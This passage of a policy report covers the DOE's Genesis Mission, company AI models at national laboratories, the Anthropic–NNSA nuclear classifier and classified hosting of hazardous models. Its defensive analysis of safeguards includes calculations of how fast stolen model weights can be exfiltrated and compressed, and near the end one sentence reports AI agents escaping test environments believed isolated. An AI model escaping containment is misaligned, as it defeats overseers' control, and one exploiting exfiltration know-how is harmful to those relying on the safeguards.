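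Two of the five platform services in the experiment, the data store and Flowcept, were not yet fully part of the platform. The Oak Ridge team could use them, but the data store needs further work before other teams can use it on the same terms. The experiment therefore shows that the parts can work together at one laboratory with its own computer specialists. It is not yet known whether a university team could do the same without such specialists.

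### Projects, pledges and productivity

The DOE's first call for projects drew more than 5,000 submissions, according to Black Engineer's *Genesis Mission highlights research advancements*. The department selected 278 in July 2026. Universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four (Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026)). The largest is a three-year, $60 million project that uses AI to build and run nuclear plants faster and more cheaply.

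In October the DOE added 12 larger projects, worth $159 million, and six small ones, and put the total at 297 (Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026)). The projects in its two announcements add up to 296, and the department did not explain the difference. The new projects range from simulating a fusion machine to designing enzymes. The mission now has 33 challenges, including some that other agencies proposed and one on designing weapons components.

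Other agencies have committed more than $5 billion. The Department of Defense expects to provide over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and plans to provide more than $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2027, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The National Science Foundation announced more than $400 million for 20 test beds and $100 million for datasets. These sums come to about $2 billion.

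FedScoop counted 20 participating agencies in July but around 15 in November. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) put the number at "more than 15" in July, which is compatible with 20. The November figure is probably lower because the agencies were counted differently. GovCIO Media, for example, names the National Institute of Standards and Technology separately, although it is part of the Department of Commerce. FedScoop gives the same total of over $5 billion in both months and does not report that any agency left.

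Private partners had committed more than $800 million by July, according to the Department of Energy (2026), and $2.5 billion by November. Much of this is computing time and access to models, not cash. Companies can value these contributions at the price they charge customers, which may be well above the added cost of supplying them. These totals don't measure how much of the computing time scientists have used.

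None of these totals measures scientific output. The DOE wants the mission to double the productivity and impact of American research and development within a decade. The order does not include this aim, and the department's July announcements give no baseline or unit for measuring it. Gil puts the country's annual spending on research and development at $1 trillion, so even a much smaller improvement would be valuable if someone could detect it.

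One early measurement comes from the plant experiment, where the old procedure took about 12 hours of a scientist's time. Rosendo and colleagues report that the new system cut analysis time by a factor of roughly 600 and extracted about 100 times as many traits. The biologists expect the system to at least double their productivity in experiments where analysis is the bottleneck, but this is a forecast by project participants.

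A very fast analysis does not make the whole experiment equally fast. If analysis takes a share *p* of the work and becomes *s* times faster, the work as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

With *s* = 600, this factor reaches 2 only if analysis was slightly more than half of the work. If it was a tenth, the gain is about 11 per cent. The plants in the experiment still needed 40 days. However, the formula leaves out the benefit of catching a watering failure in time, which could save an entire experiment. Nobody seems to have measured either effect across the mission's other projects, so no result yet bears on the national aim.

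### Who has custody under the order

The order is more specific about setting the platform's purposes than about the other four functions of custody. The Secretary proposes the challenges, Kratsios coordinates the expanded list, and the Secretary reviews it every year. Participating agencies must use the platform for research that fits both the list and their own missions. The President's appointees can therefore redirect the platform without a vote in Congress, as long as they stay within existing law and budgets.

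The Secretary also operates the platform, although some of its machines may belong to cloud companies or other partners. The order calls for scientific foundation models and for agreements on sharing them, but it does not require the DOE to hold the weights of every model that researchers use. Oak Ridge had the weights of its own image model. The gateway also gives access to commercial models, which researchers can query without the laboratory having the weights. The DOE's *OpenCode Setup Reference Card* (2026) lists versions of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude among them.

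The American Science Cloud's staff review each application for an account, and the scientist who leads a project then decides who may join it, according to the cloud's *Getting Started*. The project must already have won an award. A project leader probably knows whether a new colleague is competent, but is less likely to know whether they are a security risk.

The largest gap is in judging questions and answers. The order requires compliance with classification, privacy and export-control rules, but it names nobody who may refuse a dangerous query from an approved user. This matters because biotechnology is one of the mission's priority fields. The Department of Energy's *AI Security and Safety* states that its advice to teams does not replace their home institutions' safety and export-control rules, so two researchers could put the same question to the same model under different local rules.

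Companies' own filters may still block some requests to commercial models, and the DOE could add its own filter at the gateway, but it would catch only what passes through there. DOE guidance also lets qualified teams run approved models themselves on a supercomputer if they have a plan for monitoring and governance. At Oak Ridge, the image model ran directly on Frontier, so a gateway filter could have checked the biologists' questions but not the model's work. That gap is harmless when the model measures leaf area, but if a specialised model predicted how mutations help a virus spread, someone would have to check its inputs and outputs on the supercomputer itself.

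## Company models on government machines

Most of the general-purpose AI models that DOE scientists use seem to come from companies. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that the national laboratories regularly used OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications, such as designing materials and developing quantum algorithms. That July, Livermore offered Anthropic's Claude to its entire staff. The laboratories also train their own models, but nobody appears to have published how much of their AI work uses each kind.

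To use a model, a laboratory can install a company's weights on its own computer, send questions to a copy that the company or a cloud provider runs, or train a model itself. The choice affects who can change the model, who can see the questions and who can cut off access.

### Company weights at Los Alamos

Los Alamos inaugurated its Venado supercomputer in 2024. The machine has 2,560 Nvidia chips that each combine an ordinary processor with one suited to AI, and 920 with ordinary processors only. Researchers used it for open science in its first year, including work on new materials, disease treatment and the resilience of the power grid.

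OpenAI and Los Alamos announced their agreement on the same day in January 2025 but described it differently. OpenAI presented Venado as a machine for fields such as renewable energy and astrophysics, and did not mention a classified network. Los Alamos listed similar scientific uses but also said Venado would move to a classified network, which researchers from all three NNSA laboratories would share.

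Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by 28 August the move was complete and Venado was running OpenAI's o3. The laboratory said it had always planned to use the machine for national security. The new work included studying how plutonium ages and developing safeguards against biological threats. NNSA (2025) gave more routine examples of its AI work, such as analysing diagnostic data and improving how its facilities run. Neither announcement reports a scientific result obtained with o3.

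OpenAI had released GPT-5, the successor to o3, three weeks earlier. A short delay is unsurprising on a classified network, because staff have to bring in each new model and check it before use. But the delay means that scientists doing the most sensitive work may have an older model than the public can use in ChatGPT. Neither Los Alamos nor OpenAI seems to have announced a newer model on Venado since.

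Los Alamos runs the machine and presumably controls the accounts. OpenAI probably can't watch the questions from its own offices or replace the model overnight, as it can with ChatGPT. But it keeps some influence because it helps review uses and trained refusals into the weights. Los Alamos might be technically able to train these refusals away, but the public does not know whether its contract allows this.

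The move also forced Venado's open research elsewhere, although OpenAI's announcement had emphasised that kind of research. Los Alamos said it would install another AI machine for basic science in 2026.

### Company models through a cloud

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory subscribed to Claude for Enterprise, Anthropic's product for large organisations. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that about 10,000 of the laboratory's scientists and other staff could use it, after a pilot programme and a demonstration day for about 3,200 of them. The uses included fusion research, code for supercomputers and the analysis of radioactive or chemical releases.

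With this product, the laboratory can set each employee's permissions and keep an audit log. The weights stay on servers that Anthropic or a cloud company runs, so Anthropic can improve the model, tighten its filters or withdraw a version without anyone at Livermore installing anything. The laboratory gets new models quickly and buys no chips, but its scientists must send their questions and data to someone else's computers. They therefore can't do secret work on an ordinary commercial service, though the NNSA has since approved a classified cloud that it developed with Amazon.

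The American Science Cloud's gateway works in a similar way for commercial models, but it puts a government service between the scientist and the company. Although this makes it easier to switch suppliers, the new model may not work as well. A team that has spent months checking one model's answers about protein structures would have to check the replacement's answers too.

Anthropic has also offered closer cooperation. When it announced a multi-year partnership under the Genesis Mission, the company said it "seeks to provide" researchers with Claude and a team of engineers, who could build agents for the DOE's priority problems and connect Claude to scientific instruments. The announcement refers to "potential future arrangements", so it is better evidence of what the company wanted to sell than of what the laboratories had received.

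Low prices may have encouraged the use of company models in government. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* describes how Anthropic and several competitors offered their services to federal agencies for $1 a year. The offer is good value while it lasts, but an agency that builds its procedures around a nearly free product could find it expensive to leave when the price goes up.

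### Models the laboratories train

A laboratory that trains its own model can hold the weights, inspect the training data and change the model's behaviour without a company's permission. The image model used to measure pennycress leaves at Oak Ridge is a partial example because the team adapted an existing model to its own plants.

The more ambitious projects are harder to assess. Argonne's AuroraGPT project trains language models for science on the laboratory's Aurora supercomputer. In 2023 Intel, which supplied Aurora's processors, announced a plan for models of up to a trillion weights, but no finished model of that size appears to be public. The size and state of the models from ModCon, the DOE's model-building consortium, are unclear.

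Memory requirements show why a laboratory might run a leading model but not train one. A model with a trillion weights fills about 2,000 gigabytes. Each of Venado's AI chips has roughly 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so about two dozen chips could run one copy, and the whole machine could run about a hundred copies.

Training is much more demanding. Suppose a model takes 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Each AI chip on Venado can do at most about 10^15 suitable operations a second, and 40 per cent of that is a good rate in practice. The time needed is then

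10^26 / (2,560 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 10^8 seconds,

or a little over three years. A company with 100,000 similar chips, which the largest private clusters already had in 2024, would need about a month.

El Capitan at Livermore, a larger DOE machine than Venado, has about 44,000 processors of comparable speed and could in principle finish the same job in two or three months. But the NNSA bought El Capitan to simulate nuclear weapons and would have to suspend most of that work during the run. The leading models of 2026 probably need several times as many operations as this example, and a developer also needs computing time for experiments before the final training run.

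The funding gap is larger. Other agencies and private partners have pledged a combined $7.5 billion or so to the Genesis Mission over more than one year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI.

Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, accepts that the government has lost its lead. For about 30 years, his agency was the most important customer for high-performance computing because it needed to model thermonuclear explosions. With AI, he said, the government "can no longer set the pace" and could not keep up if it took five to seven years to buy a computer. In FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, he compares AI to a river where companies are in the fastest current and an agency that builds its own silo drifts towards the bank.

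Williams made his argument for buying cloud services at an Amazon Web Services conference, where the audience was sure to welcome it. He is still probably right about general models. His argument is weaker for specialised models, such as one of ageing plutonium, because no company has the data to build one and the laboratory has no competitors.

### Laboratories as evaluators

The laboratories also have knowledge that companies lack, so they have a part in the safety of models they neither own nor run. Anthropic says it became the first leading AI developer to work with the NNSA and DOE laboratories on evaluating its models in April 2024. That October, President Biden told the DOE and other agencies to test AI systems in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

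The work led to a nuclear classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of warning signs, classified at a low enough level for Anthropic's staff to read, and Anthropic used it to build the classifier.

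The NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic produced more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and sent the classifier's results to the NNSA, which checked them against the right answers. Anthropic then made improvements and repeated the process.

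In this preliminary test the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. It was right about 96.2 per cent of all prompts. These figures also reveal the composition of the test. If a share *h* of the prompts was harmful, the overall accuracy is

0.948*h* + (1 − *h*),

which equals 0.962 when *h* is about 0.73. Nearly three quarters of the prompts were therefore harmful. If there were 300 in total, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate of almost 4 per cent, by the usual 95 per cent standard.

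Almost all real conversations are harmless, so a test with so few harmless prompts can't show whether the classifier is practical. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous and that the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Among a million conversations, it would catch nine or ten dangerous ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. These rates are illustrative, because nobody has published the real ones.

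Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on real traffic. News from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic employees who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but the employees were asking dangerous questions on purpose. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the classifier was checking only a limited amount of Claude's traffic when Anthropic announced it.

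Heidy Khlaaf, a nuclear safety specialist at the AI Now Institute, calls the project "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. Her objection is reasonable, particularly as the NNSA's findings about Claude do not seem to be public. But a model might help a weapons programme without knowing any secrets, for instance by finding mistakes in calculations based on published physics. The classifier could also identify someone with bad intentions even if Claude's answer was useless to them.

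The arrangement divides one function of custody between the laboratories and Anthropic. NNSA experts decided which questions count as dangerous, and Anthropic uses a classifier to apply their judgment to millions of conversations that the experts will never see. The laboratories did not need the model's weights for this, but they needed Anthropic's cooperation, and the company could later change or remove the classifier. A laboratory that ran the model itself could make the classifier compulsory, but only for its own users.

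### The order to stop using Claude

In February 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense over permitted uses of Claude put the laboratories' access to the model at risk. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and said that no military contractor could do business with it.

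The order caused confusion from the start. PBS reported that most agencies had to stop at once and that the Pentagon had six months, but NASA said it would also meet the six-month deadline. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, ended its agreement with Anthropic the same day. By then, Claude was available across Livermore and at Lawrence Berkeley, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

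Hegseth's statement was especially hard for the laboratories to interpret because some of the contractors that operate them, or those contractors' parent companies, also work for the military. R&D World found that federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using Claude even to summarise papers or correct code. Some organisations separated their accounts by contract or began to test other models.

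An NNSA spokesperson said in March that the DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The department did not answer FedScoop's questions about phasing Claude out, and there seems to be no reliable public account of the review's outcome. A DOE reference card from 2026 lists versions of Claude on the American Science Cloud's gateway, so at least some researchers probably had access at some point that year. The card does not show whether Livermore kept its subscription or what happened to the nuclear classifier project.

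Other agencies' experience suggests that the difficulty of replacing an AI supplier depends on how an agency uses its models. About 100 engineers at the Treasury moved from Claude to other coding tools without much trouble. The State Department had built its internal chatbot to work with several models. NASA had two chatbots that relied on Claude, one still in preparation, and it was unclear whether the agency had replacements ready. A laboratory whose scientists use a model to draft code could probably switch as easily as the Treasury did, but one that has connected its instruments to AI agents and validated the results would have more to redo.

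### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws against it, as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* explains. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin first suspended the government's measures while the case continued. Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services then regained access to Claude and their old conversations, according to TechRadar's *Judge blocks Trump crackdown on Anthropic, restoring Claude access*.

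On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it due process. She permanently blocked the ban and one of the two supply chain designations. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* notes that her ruling does not oblige any agency to buy from Anthropic. The government won on the claims against agencies that had not acted on the ban or had taken only temporary steps, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. It isn't clear whether the DOE was one of those agencies.

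The government had argued that Anthropic might keep hidden access to its models after the military installed them. Lin found that the company had no such access to models in national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She also thought it telling that officials were discussing the use of Anthropic's newer Mythos model for sensitive work. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported in April that the National Security Agency was already using Mythos. In June, the government restricted Mythos 5 under export rules for a few weeks.

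The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached a different result on the second designation, upholding the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once prevented it from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. On this reading of the law, a supplier can be a security risk because of what its product will not do, even if the supplier does not want to help an enemy.

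The same reasoning could apply to most AI developers, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI, which agreed to supply the Pentagon as Anthropic was losing its place, said that its agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Anthropic's critics still have a fair point that a laboratory should not discover during a nuclear emergency that the model refuses to discuss the weapon.

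On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the government-wide ban is blocked, but the Pentagon's remaining designation stands and could still affect the laboratories' military work.

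Holding the weights would have protected the laboratories from only some of this. If Anthropic had withdrawn Claude, a laboratory with its own copy might have kept using it, if the contract allowed. But the President ordered agencies to stop, and a laboratory would have had to obey whether the weights were in its own building or on Amazon's servers. The President could give the same order about a model that the DOE had trained itself. Access to several companies' models protects better against the loss of one supplier, although it gives each company some influence over what the laboratories can do.

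## Classified supercomputing as a way to host a hazardous model

The NNSA laboratories have long kept software that could do great harm if it leaked. Their physicists simulate nuclear weapons with programs called weapons codes, which they run on classified supercomputers for a small group of cleared specialists. A laboratory could host a hazardous AI model using the same buildings, networks and rules. This arrangement would protect the weights fairly well, but it is poorly suited to a model that many scientists need to query every day.

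### Simulation after the end of testing

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992, but the laboratories still had to judge whether the ageing weapons would work. According to NNSA (2024), the government launched the Stockpile Stewardship Program for this purpose in 1995, along with a programme to develop the necessary computers and software. Simulation replaced much of the evidence that test explosions used to provide, though the laboratories still inspect weapons and do experiments on their parts.

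A simulation divides the weapon into small cells and calculates how conditions in each cell change over very short time steps. Halving the width of the cells in all three dimensions gives eight times as many cells. The time steps usually must also be halved, so the amount of computation grows about sixteenfold. This growth is one reason the NNSA has kept buying faster machines.

One of the programme's early computers did about a trillion calculations a second. El Capitan, at Livermore, does nearly two million times as many. It led the world ranking in November 2024, but TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) puts it second in June 2026, behind the Chinese machine LineShine. El Capitan's speed is listed as 1.809 exaflops (1.809 × 10^18 calculations a second) and LineShine's as 2.198 exaflops. The ranking measures how fast a computer solves a huge system of linear equations, so it is only a rough guide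 to how well the computer would run an AI model.

El Capitan cost $600 million, according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025). All three NNSA laboratories share it, and Livermore Vine's *The fastest in the world* (2025) reported that it would begin classified work in March 2025. Its purposes include finer three-dimensional simulations and large sets of runs that help scientists estimate uncertainty and train AI models, according to slides in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Scaling El Capitan* (2025).

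Livermore also has Tuolumne, a smaller machine of similar design for unclassified research. The laboratory planned for it to have 10 to 15 per cent of El Capitan's performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tuolumne is El Capitan's Little Brother with 200+ PetaFLOPS Performance*. That would mean roughly 4,400 to 6,600 processors, more than the number of AI chips in Venado. Either Livermore machine could therefore run many copies of a trillion-weight model. Computing power is not the main obstacle to hosting a model, although the Department of Energy (2026) allows other uses of the nuclear weapons complex only if they do not impede the weapons mission.

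### What happens to a weapons code

When a physicist at Livermore writes a new part of a weapons code, it is Restricted Data without any official having to decide to classify it. The Atomic Energy Act, as the Department of Energy (1980) quotes it, defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and certain information about nuclear materials, unless the government has declassified it.

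This definition would cover an AI model that designs nuclear weapons but not one that predicts how a virus spreads. To classify the virus model, an official would have to rely on the ordinary rules for national security information. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), which replaced eight older orders in August, lists the usual things to protect as nuclear material, dangerous chemicals and pathogens, and classified matter. An unclassified virus model doesn't fit easily into this list, because it is neither a pathogen nor classified matter.

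A laboratory could still write the model into its site security plan. A federal official would have to approve the plan and formally accept any remaining risk, because the DOE does not let contractors accept it. Once approved, the plan would have the force of a DOE order. This procedure is useful for an AI model because it makes a named official answerable for hosting it.

Training a model on Restricted Data creates a harder problem, because a classification officer can't redact a trillion weights the way they would black out the secret paragraphs of a report. Each weight may reflect a little of everything in the training data. Tests can show that a model can reveal a secret, but they can't prove that it never will. A cautious laboratory would therefore treat the whole model as Restricted Data and every answer as possibly secret until someone had checked it. The DOE's rules for nuclear weapon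 data refer to documents, materials and hardware, so applying them to weights takes some interpretation.

If a model trained entirely on public papers combined published physics into a correct detail of a nuclear weapon's design, that detail would arguably be Restricted Data as soon as the model produced it. A university running the model could then hold nuclear secrets without having received any classified material.

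#### Who may see it

The physicist's colleagues need both a clearance and a need to know before they can use the code. The Department of Energy's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026) requires a Q clearance, or an equivalent, for Secret Restricted Data. The lower L clearance is enough only for Confidential Restricted Data. Some subjects fall into further categories called Sigmas. Sigmas 14 and 15 cover the features that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon, and Sigma 20 covers improvised nuclear devices. Anyone who sees Sigma 14 or 15 material needs a separate documented authorisation (Department of Energy, 2026).

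Until August 2026, another category, Sigma 18, covered complete weapon designs and the codes used to design them. The DOE abolished it, so the physicist's code now falls under the ordinary rules for nuclear weapon data unless its contents belong in one of the remaining Sigma categories.

These partitions are hard to reproduce inside an AI model. A laboratory can put each file in the right category, but training mixes their contents. If a model has learned from three categories, only people authorised for all three can safely use it. The laboratory could train a separate model for each combination, but *n* categories have up to 2^*n* − 1 combinations, which is seven for three categories and 31 for five.

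A better solution would be to train the model only on material that all its users may see and to keep the rest in ordinary files. When someone asked a question, a search program would find the relevant files that person may read and give them to the model along with the question. The laboratory could then enforce need-to-know on the files, as it does now. The model would probably be less capable than one trained on everything, because it would have only a few pages of the restricted material to work from for each question.

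#### Where it runs

The code runs on a classified network that is air-gapped, or physically separated from the internet and other outside networks. DOE rules allow nuclear weapon data only on networks that can check each person's right to see the specific information they open. The rules also allow certified, encrypted links between secure sites, so the laboratories can still be connected to each other.

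The air gap carries over to AI models better than any other part of the classified system. A foreign hacker can't send commands to the computer or download the weights over the internet. The attacker has to recruit an employee, tamper with equipment before it arrives or get into the building, all of which are riskier than hacking in remotely.

Classified supercomputing is less convenient for science than for weapons work. A weapons code can stay useful for years with carefully chosen updates, but a model for biology or materials soon needs new papers and measurements. Staff have to bring these onto the isolated system, and an adversary could have planted text in them that makes the model misbehave. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) recommends holding outside data in a separate area until software and human reviewers have checked it. It acknowledges that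 no existing method reliably detects such text when a skilled adversary has written it.

#### What may leave

Most of the code's results never leave the classified network. Before the physicist can send nuclear weapon data to another site, someone must check that the recipient has the right clearance and a need to know. If the data is leaving the nuclear weapons complex, someone must also review its contents and markings.

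These checks are manageable for a weapons code, which perhaps a few hundred specialists use and whose results mainly interest other cleared people. A general scientific model would have many more users, and they would ask more varied questions. Suppose 1,000 scientists outside the laboratory each asked 20 questions a day, and a reviewer needed five minutes to check each answer. The checks would take about 1,670 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 210 people.

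If a software filter approved 98 per cent of the answers and sent the rest to people, four or five reviewers would be enough. But any harmful answer it wrongly approved would go straight to users. The nuclear classifier that Anthropic and the NNSA built missed about one harmful prompt in twenty in its first test. That rate may be acceptable for a company's public chatbot, which has no nuclear secrets to reveal, but it is high for a model trained on them.

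The review is unnecessary if everyone who uses the model is cleared for everything in it and the answers stay on the classified network. A classified computer is therefore suitable for a model that helps weapons scientists interpret old test data, but not for a vaccine model, because most vaccine researchers have no clearance.

### How long it takes to steal a model

Even behind an air gap, some information has to leave the computer that holds the weights, because users need answers. A thief who got into that computer could try to send the weights out by the same route, and the speed of the connection would determine how long this took.

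If a model has *N* weights of *b* bits each and the connection carries *r* bits a second, copying the model takes *N* × *b* / *r* seconds. A trillion weights at one byte (eight bits) each make a file of one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. At one gigabit a second, an ordinary speed for an office network, a thief could copy the file in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At one megabit a second, copying it would take about 93 days, and security staff would have a much better chance of noticing the theft.

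A slow connection can be enough for people who only read text. A 500-word answer is about 24,000 bits, so even a connection of one megabit per second can carry 3.6 million answers a day. The table compares three limits.

| Limit on outgoing data | Trillion weights, one byte each | Trillion weights, compressed to one bit each | Billion weights, one byte each | 500-word answers per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
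| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes | 8 seconds | 3.6 billion |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 12 days | 2.2 hours | 3.6 million |
| 10 kilobits a second | 25 years | 3.2 years | 9 days | 36,000 |

The column for compressed weights matters because a thief does not need a perfect copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work by Brown and Mazieka that found a thief could probably compress a model to about one bit per weight. The thief would then have to retrain the damaged copy, at some expense. A limit that seems adequate for the full file may therefore give defenders only an eighth of the time they expect.

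Defenders can use compression as well. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that text generally compresses much better than weights do, so a data centre could tighten its limit without reducing the number of answers. It also suggests never letting the strongest model write to the user. A weaker model outside would ask it short questions, receive replies of a few bits, and write the full answer. At Livermore, the stronger model could in principle run on an isolated machine and the weaker one on Tuolumne, though the laboratory would have to approve a connection between them.

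The limit works much less well for small models. A specialised model of virus genetics might have a billion weights, and a thief could copy it in about two hours at one megabit a second. The limit would also slow down a scientist who wanted a million candidate molecules or a set of detailed images. The most dangerous scientific models may well be small ones with large outputs, and a laboratory would have to rely on other safeguards for those.

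The limit also does not stop a harmful answer from getting out. Instructions for making a virus more contagious could fit in a few kilobytes, which the slowest connection in the table would send in seconds.

### RAND's levels and the laboratories

The research organisation RAND (2024) recommended output limits as part of a five-level security scale for model weights, which it drew up after interviewing 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. Each level includes the measures of those below it. Level 2 should stop most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers, and level 3 should stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the leading state agencies. It adds hardware-enforced output limits because attackers this capable may be able to change any software.

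Level 5 is meant to protect against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It requires a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, and protection equivalent to that of Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, the most sensitive intelligence. RAND wrote that nobody could yet reach this level and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. RAND made small changes to the report in June 2024 and does not seem to have published a newer version of the levels.

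National laboratories meet some of the requirements for level 5, including isolated networks, guarded buildings and cleared staff. But an air gap alone is not enough, because level 5 also includes the hardware limits of level 4 and much else. Nobody outside the government seems to know whether the classified supercomputers have these limits. Such limits would be a nuisance for weapons simulation, which produces enormous files that scientists want to move.

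The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate users, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive. Both sides could be right about different models. The figures in the table support the first view for a very large model that returns text, and the second for a small model or one that returns a lot of data.

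RAND's scale also has a gap in the part that laboratory custody would need most, which is serving users at level 5. At that level the weights are completely isolated "except for production use" (answering users' questions), but RAND said that more research was needed before an organisation could offer such use.

Thiergart and colleagues try to fill this gap. Their draft comes from a non-profit task force whose participants include security staff from AI companies. It assumes an attacker with a budget of up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years. The weights stay in a "weight enclave", an isolated set of computers within a larger network that has no outside connections. Each enclave must be in a single building. Hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted drives under guard. To save capacity, the enclave can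 process the model's results and send out only the part people need.

The draft partly supports the case for laboratory custody. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a company can investigate its employees thoroughly enough, and they ask whether level 5 will need government involvement. They also note that government bodies and their contractors can get stronger encryption equipment than private companies normally can. A laboratory's other advantages are less clear, because today's commercial AI chips lack some of the protections the draft requires, and a laboratory would use the same chips.

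Some valuable knowledge lies outside the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the scale to methods for improving AI systems, and points out that people can pass on some of these in a short conversation. A laboratory that only stored a company's model would have few such secrets of its own, but one that trained leading models would have many. Limiting the data that leaves its computers would not stop an engineer from passing them on from memory.

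### A cloud for nuclear secrets

On 30 June 2026 the NNSA announced a classified cloud developed with Amazon Web Services. According to NNSA (2026), it is the first cloud authorised to process Secret Restricted Data across the whole nuclear weapons complex. Laboratories, factories and other sites can use it to share engineering tools, run simulations and analyse data. It will also host the agency's first work under the Genesis Mission.

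The NNSA had already given Amazon a contract called "AWS Genesis Demonstrator" without competitive bidding. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA explores pilot project with AWS for Genesis, fed spending site says* (2026) reports that the contract is worth between $10 million and $30.7 million, is paid from the weapons budget, and ends in January 2027 with a possible extension to 2029. That is small compared with El Capitan's $600 million, which suggests that the agency is still trying the idea out.

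The cloud presumably remains cut off from the public internet, as the rules for such data require, but the sites would be less isolated from one another. Williams wants commercial cloud platforms to replace isolated development environments, according to Jamison (2026), in *NNSA's Brandon Williams Urges Faster AI Procurement Under Genesis Mission*. For an AI model, this could improve security in some ways. The NNSA could keep a single copy of the weights, when it might otherwise need one at each laboratory. It could also record all questions in one place and install each correction once for all the laboratories.

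A shared cloud makes mistakes more damaging. If an administrator gave a user too much access on an isolated machine at Los Alamos, the damage would probably be limited to what was on that machine. A similar mistake on the cloud could expose material from several sites. The NNSA said that its cloud maintains the necessary boundaries between users, but those boundaries are now mostly software.

Amazon's involvement divides custody again, because the NNSA presumably decides who may use the cloud and for what, while Amazon supplies at least part of the system that would store the weights. It isn't clear who maintains the machines or whether any leading AI model runs on them. Amazon says it gives the national laboratories access to its own chips and to frontier models, but it may not be referring to the classified cloud.

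The cloud could still satisfy much of what Thiergart and colleagues propose if the NNSA kept the weights in one building and let the other sites send only questions and receive only answers. The authorisation does not prove that the cloud meets level 5, RAND's top security level, because it covers information at the Secret level, while level 5 calls for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence.

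The NNSA is meanwhile buying two more supercomputers of its own, Mission and Vision, for Los Alamos. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build them with Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors (NNSA, 2026). The agency expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028 and wants the machines to run AI agents as well as simulations. Agents are a new kind of user for a classified computer. A weapons code runs the calculation its user has set up and then stops, whereas an agent chooses which files to open and which programs to start. The laboratory therefore has to ensure that an agent can never access more than the person using it can.

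An air gap would limit the harm from an agent that ignored its instructions, but the laboratory would have to test the gap rather than assume it works. In 2026, agents from more than one company escaped test environments that their developers had believed were isolated.

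## Security clearances and the laboratories' security record

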